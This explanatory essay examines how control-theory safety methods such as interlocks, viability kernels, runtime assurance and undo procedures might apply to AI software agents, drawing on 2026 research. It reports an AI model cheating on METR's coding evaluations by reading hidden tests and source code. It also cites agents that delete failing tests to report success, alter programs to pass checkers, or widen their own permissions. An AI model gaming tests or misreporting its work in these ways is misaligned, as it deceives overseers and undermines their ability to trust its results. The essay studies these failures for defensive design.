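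METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR's score, called a 50% time horizon, is the length of task at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that this length is the time a person would need, not the time the model runs.

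Sol sometimes got the right answer by breaking the rules. In one task, it submitted intermediate work containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer. METR (2026) calls this cheating and calculates the score in three ways.

| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
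| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tests can measure reliably |

Counting cheating as success checks only the endpoint, while counting it as failure also checks the path. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The usual method depends on detecting the cheating, and METR thinks the wording of the instructions may affect how often models cheat. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

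The example shows that the path matters for software agents too, but not that the methods for keeping aircraft and robots on valid paths will work for these agents. Several groups of researchers tried to adapt those methods in 2026.

### Checking and acting in one step

An airlock's interlock can rely on its pressure gauge because the pressure hardly changes between the reading and the opening of the door. In a computer system, another program can change everything in that interval. Fernandez (2026), in *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, gives the example of an agent that may write to a file only if nobody has locked it:

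1. The agent requests permission to write. The file is unlocked, so the checker grants permission.
2. Another program locks the file.
3. The agent writes to the locked file, using the permission it already has.

Fernandez models the agent and its surroundings as a set of states with labelled transitions, some made by the agent and others by the environment. He calls an action *admissible* in a state if the rules permit it there. In a *split* system, checking and acting are separate transitions, so the environment can come between them:

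$$s \xrightarrow{\text{check}} s_D \xrightarrow{\text{environment}} s^* \xrightarrow{\text{act}} s'$$

Here the checker approves the action in $s$, where it is admissible, but the system executes it in $s^*$, where it is not. An *atomic* system checks and acts in a single transition, so the environment cannot change the state in between. The theorem is that every split system has some execution containing an inadmissible action, and no atomic system does.

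The theorem has two main assumptions. First, the checker allows some admissible action, and the environment can make an action inadmissible. Second, the environment can act at any moment between the check and the action, and the checker can neither prevent nor predict this.

As written, the first assumption is too weak, because its two halves can be about different actions. Suppose an agent may always read files and may never write to them. Both halves hold, but a split system never lets through a forbidden action, because the environment can't change what is forbidden. The theorem requires a single action that is admissible in some state and that the environment can then make inadmissible. With that correction, the three steps of the file example are a complete proof.

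The result is less dramatic than it sounds, because Fernandez counts any system that prevents interference as atomic. A program that locks the file before the check and unlocks it after the write qualifies, as does a database transaction that includes both steps. The problem, which security engineers have long known as a "time-of-check to time-of-use" error, doesn't arise if nothing else is running. Designers can use the theorem to see what a lock has to cover, which is useful because they often put the policy check outside it. Fernandez classifies several widely used permission systems as split and his own protocol as atomic.

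He also extends the argument to human approval. If an agent refers a payment to a supervisor, the account balance may change between the supervisor's approval and the payment. Asking a person therefore doesn't remove the need to check and act in one step.

Control engineers often solve a similar problem with a margin. For a car, a little extra distance covers the delay between checks. A margin can't help with a file that is either locked or unlocked, but it can help with a bank balance. If other programs can withdraw at most £100 between the check and the payment, the checker can require £100 more than the payment needs. Neither a margin nor a lock works for things the agent's owner doesn't control. An agent buying a flight can't lock the price on the airline's website while it checks the budget, unless the airline offers to hold the fare.

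### Are behavioural statistics a state?

Fernandez's rule applies to one action at a time, so it could allow an action after which every possible sequence of later actions breaks a rule. Viability theory deals with such situations. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) apply its terms to agents whose behaviour changes gradually.

Their "behavioural state" is a list of statistics that includes the recent mix of transaction outcomes and tool calls, how far that mix has drifted from a reference, how differently the system treats different groups of customers, and the current thresholds. The "viability space" contains the states in which drift, unfairness and instability are all below their limits.

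One of Marín and Chaudhary's examples shows that these statistics aren't enough to predict what the system can do next, so they aren't a state in the control-theoretic sense. An attacker has an agent attempt five transfers of \$4,800 to the same destination within 30 minutes, each below the \$5,000 limit that would require a second approval. After four transfers, the drift measure is about 0.002 against a limit of 0.085, and their overall index, which runs from −1 to 1, is still about 0.91. The system blocks the fifth transfer only because a separate rule checks the sequence of transfers.

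An agent that had sent the four transfers to four different destinations could have the same statistics, but its next transfer might be harmless. The list leaves out information that the rule needs, just as a car's present speed isn't enough to check a limit on its average speed. Adding the number and total amount of recent transfers to each destination would fix this case. Marín and Chaudhary deliberately keep the sequence rule separate, so they don't claim that the index would catch the attack.

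The paper also leaves the choice of a model for the dynamics to future work, and nobody can calculate a viability kernel without knowing how the state can change. It does prove that a kernel exists, in a theorem described as "deliberately weak", but only because the system may always stop and every stopped state counts as viable. By the same reasoning, every car with its brakes on would be safe, however close it was to the wall.

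The index can also make a system look safer than it is because it averages three margins. In another example, an agent screening loan applications gradually blocks more applicants from a minority group. After 300 applications, the forecast is that the index will reach zero after another 1,219. The system would break its fairness limit after about 181 more, while the other two margins kept the average high. Marín and Chaudhary call this forecast conservative, but it errs in the dangerous direction by overestimating the time left. They avoid the harm in their example with a separate limit on the difference between groups, and they label each state by its worst margin instead of the average. This labelling is closer to Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which uses the smallest margin.

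All these figures come from calculations with assumed inputs. Marín and Chaudhary have written the software but have not yet measured how well it detects problems.

### Rules that get lost along the way

A furnace controller's rules stay the same while it runs, but a language-model agent often keeps its rules as text, which can change whenever the agent summarises its work or passes a job to another agent. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls this *constraint drift*. In one of its examples, an instruction not to delete anything outside the folder for login code turns into "clean up irrelevant files".

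Rules can lose their force in other ways. Permission to read a file may become permission to edit it, or a password may end up in a message between agents. A log may record a deletion without showing who authorised it. An agent may delete a failing test so it can report success. In all these cases, the final answer can look acceptable.

The rules in force determine what an agent may do next, so they belong in the state, and a careless summary of the conversation loses part of that state. Li and colleagues propose keeping the important rules outside the conversation, in a digitally signed record. Before any critical action, a checker confirms that the agent is using the current record and has the necessary permission, that protected data isn't being sent anywhere forbidden, and that the action obeys every rule. The furnace monitor similarly stores "purged" where the burner's controls can't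 change it.

Li and colleagues sketch a proof that every critical action that takes place has passed these checks. The proof assumes that no critical action can bypass the checker and that the checker correctly identifies what each action will do. The second assumption is hard to meet because a command that runs a script, for example, can do anything the script does. When an action's effect is uncertain, they advise repairing the action, running it in isolation or asking someone with more authority to decide.

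They tested part of the design on 4,979 recorded runs from AgentLeak, a collection of tasks in healthcare, finance, law and business. The figures below are the shares of runs that leaked protected information.

| Safeguard | Leaks in the final output | Leaks in messages or shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 68.8% |
| Filter on the final output | 2.9% | 68.8% |
| Check on every recorded channel | 2.9% | 4.6% |

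The filter on the final output removed most of the visible leaks and none of the internal ones. This is good evidence that an endpoint check can miss most violations. The evidence for the full proposal is weaker, because the test covered leaks and record-keeping but not the passing of permissions between agents. The checker was also applied to finished runs, so the agents couldn't react when it removed something. A live agent might fail without that information or look for it elsewhere.

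The researchers also compared several policies for what to remove. The strictest policy prevented all leaks, but it also removed all the information the agents were allowed to share. The best one kept all the permitted information and reduced the leak rate to 1.7%.

### Can a single safeguard be enough?

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that it can't, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. Its example is a care-home robot that has to visit three rooms before 15:00 without disturbing residents who are resting. A checker can compare the plan with these instructions before the robot moves. Only an up-to-date picture of the building will show that one room is closed for a clinical procedure, and only a monitor that runs during the journey can respond when a resident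 steps into the corridor.

They therefore want three layers, each certified separately: one for the instructions and policies, one for the surroundings and one for the motion. If the layers do their jobs with probabilities $p_U$, $p_O$ and $p_F$, then

$$\Pr(\text{safe}) \geq p_U + p_O + p_F - 2$$

If three layers each work 99% of the time, all three work together at least 97% of the time, even if their failures are related. That guarantee is modest, because a 97% success rate per task would still leave about a 95% chance of at least one failure in 100 independent tasks.

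The argument shows that checking the plan alone isn't enough, but it is less convincing as a case for exactly three layers. A single monitor could check the plan, the surroundings and the motion in turn, and Bensalem and colleagues would count this as three stages inside one component. The formula also holds for any three events, so it doesn't particularly support their way of dividing the work.

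The main difficulty is estimating the probabilities. Each step in an agent's run depends on earlier steps, so standard methods that assume independent samples don't apply. The estimates also stop being valid whenever the developer changes the language model. Bensalem and colleagues present these as open problems, and their architecture is a proposal illustrated with invented figures. They cite a benchmark on which none of 16 popular agents scored above 60% for safety, but say this result is consistent with their argument rather than proof of it.

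### Agents that change themselves

The methods so far assume that the rules of motion stay the same. An agent that can edit its own instructions, tools or settings may change those rules while it runs, and a proof about the old version may not apply to the new one. One solution is to make the agent's version part of the state. Each change the agent makes to itself is then a transition, valid only if it leads to an acceptable version.

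The computer scientist Diana Gordon worked on this problem around 2000, for agents whose plans were small automata. She showed that some kinds of learning step always preserve certain properties, so nobody has to verify them again. For instance, removing a transition from a plan can't break a safety property, though it may remove the only route to shutdown. For other steps, she developed faster ways of repeating the check.

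*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides a similar guarantee for agents built on language models. One language model writes programs that call other models, and training then adjusts those models. The user specifies what must be true of each program's output. The system proves that this holds for every valid input and every possible setting of the models the program calls, so further training can't invalidate the proof.

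The guarantee can be this strong because the proof doesn't depend on what the models do. A wrapper around each call checks the model's output and tries again if the output breaks the contract. If the attempts run out, the wrapper uses a simple verified fallback, as Sha's sorting program does with Bubble Sort.

In one of their tests, an agent adds notes to a program so that a proof checker can verify it. Earlier agents had cheated by quietly altering the program, so the contract requires the program to stay the same apart from the notes. The new agents never broke the contract and succeeded on 97.0% of a standard set of problems, compared with 86.9% for the best rival. The guarantee covers only the contract, which an agent could satisfy by returning the program with no notes, even though that would be useless. The user must also supply trustworthy checkers, which is easier for checking that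 a program is unchanged than for checking that a customer received good advice.

Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *EvoUndo*, ask whether an agent can reverse its changes to itself. If an agent raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60, the new setting doesn't reveal the old one. The agent must record the 30 before making the change, and must also record whether the setting existed at all. In simplified form, the requirement is

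$$u(m(s), w(s)) \simeq s$$

where $m$ is the change, $w(s)$ is what the agent recorded beforehand, $u$ is the undo procedure, and $\simeq$ means "the same in every respect that the test covers". The procedure has to work from many starting states, not only from the one in which the agent designed it.

A language model was given 600 tasks that called for a change to an agent's own software. It produced 478 changes that improved the agent, but 197 of these (41%) failed the recovery test. An ordinary performance test would have accepted all 197.

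Sah and colleagues then gave the model up to four attempts to repair each of the 197 undo procedures. At first it repaired none, because most needed operations that its undo language didn't have, such as restoring a file or closing a network connection. When the researchers added these operations, the model repaired 180, so its skill was only part of the problem.

These results come from sampled states in a simulated environment, so they aren't proofs. Restoring saved copies of the affected parts, a much simpler method, worked better than EvoUndo. When later changes had affected other parts of the software, the saved copies restored all 300 test cases, compared with 243 for EvoUndo. When later changes had affected the same parts, the saved copies restored 159 and EvoUndo 131. EvoUndo never succeeded where the saved copies failed. Sah and colleagues intend EvoUndo for situations where saved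 copies aren't available or aren't enough, but they haven't shown that it works better there.

Being able to undo a change doesn't make it safe. If an agent makes a password public for an hour and then restores the old setting, its software is back in its original state, but somebody may have copied the password. The test doesn't cover effects on outside systems or effects that nobody can reverse.

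### The case against transfer

Control theory's methods differ in what they need, so some can carry over to software agents even if others can't. For a car approaching a wall, engineers have a short list of state variables, an equation of motion, brakes of known strength and a precise definition of a crash. Software agents often have none of these, so a sceptic could say that these papers use the vocabulary of control theory without the conditions that make it work.

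| Method | What it needs | Can a software agent's designers supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock | a way to block an action until a condition holds | yes, if every relevant action goes through it |
| Inductive invariant | an account of every possible step | for the permission system or a wrapper, but not for the language model |
| Viability kernel | the dynamics and the constraint set | only in small, well-understood surroundings |
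| Barrier function | a margin and its rate of change | not yet in a form that supports a proof |
| Runtime assurance | a backup and the states from which it works | where a fallback or an undo procedure exists |

In principle an agent has a state, which includes the model's parameters, the text the model is working from, the agent's memory, and every computer and person the agent deals with. Nobody can record all of this. Li and colleagues in effect answer that a monitor needs only the part that matters to its rules, such as who has permission to do what and which data are confidential. This works well for a ban on sending messages after reading a file, which needs only one yes-or-no history variable. It doesn't help with an instruction such as "protect the company's reputation", because almost anything could turn out to matter.

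The lack of a dynamics model is a problem for some software agents but not all. No equation predicts what a language model will do next, but runtime assurance on a fighter jet doesn't need an equation for the pilot either. It needs a model of the aircraft, and for a software agent the equivalent is a model of whatever the agent acts on. Engineers can describe a booking database precisely. Suppose an agent has promised the last hotel room to two customers and the hotel forbids breaking promises. The agent hasn't broken a promise yet, but it can no longer avoid breaking one. A designer can find this dead end in a small model of the bookings and require the agent to reserve each room before promising it. No comparable model exists for the open internet or for how people will respond to an email.

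Stopping is a good backup for an agent that is only reading files, but a poor one for an agent halfway through moving a company's records between systems, when both copies may be incomplete. Software can also use transactions, saved copies and verified fallbacks as backups, and it can return to a saved state, which a car cannot do after a crash. But none of these backups can recall an email or make a leaked secret confidential again, so such actions need protection beforehand, through an interlock or a person's approval.

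Meaning is the hardest of these problems. Li and colleagues accept that "be careful with this data" differs in kind from an access rule. They want formal rules only where a rule decides whether a critical action may go ahead, and would leave the rest to written policy and human review. Bensalem and colleagues would like guarantees that weaken gradually when an assumption is slightly wrong, as they can for a robot whose position is off by a few centimetres. This requires a way to measure the distance between meanings. Counting changed words isn't enough, because adding "not" to an instruction reverses what it requires. Bensalem and colleagues say nobody has a measure suited to language models.

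Agents that cheated in METR's tests broke both kinds of rule. A designer could enforce "don't read the hidden tests" by putting the tests where the agent can't access them. But "solve the problem in the way we intended" can't be stated formally, so somebody has to examine the path the agent took and judge it.
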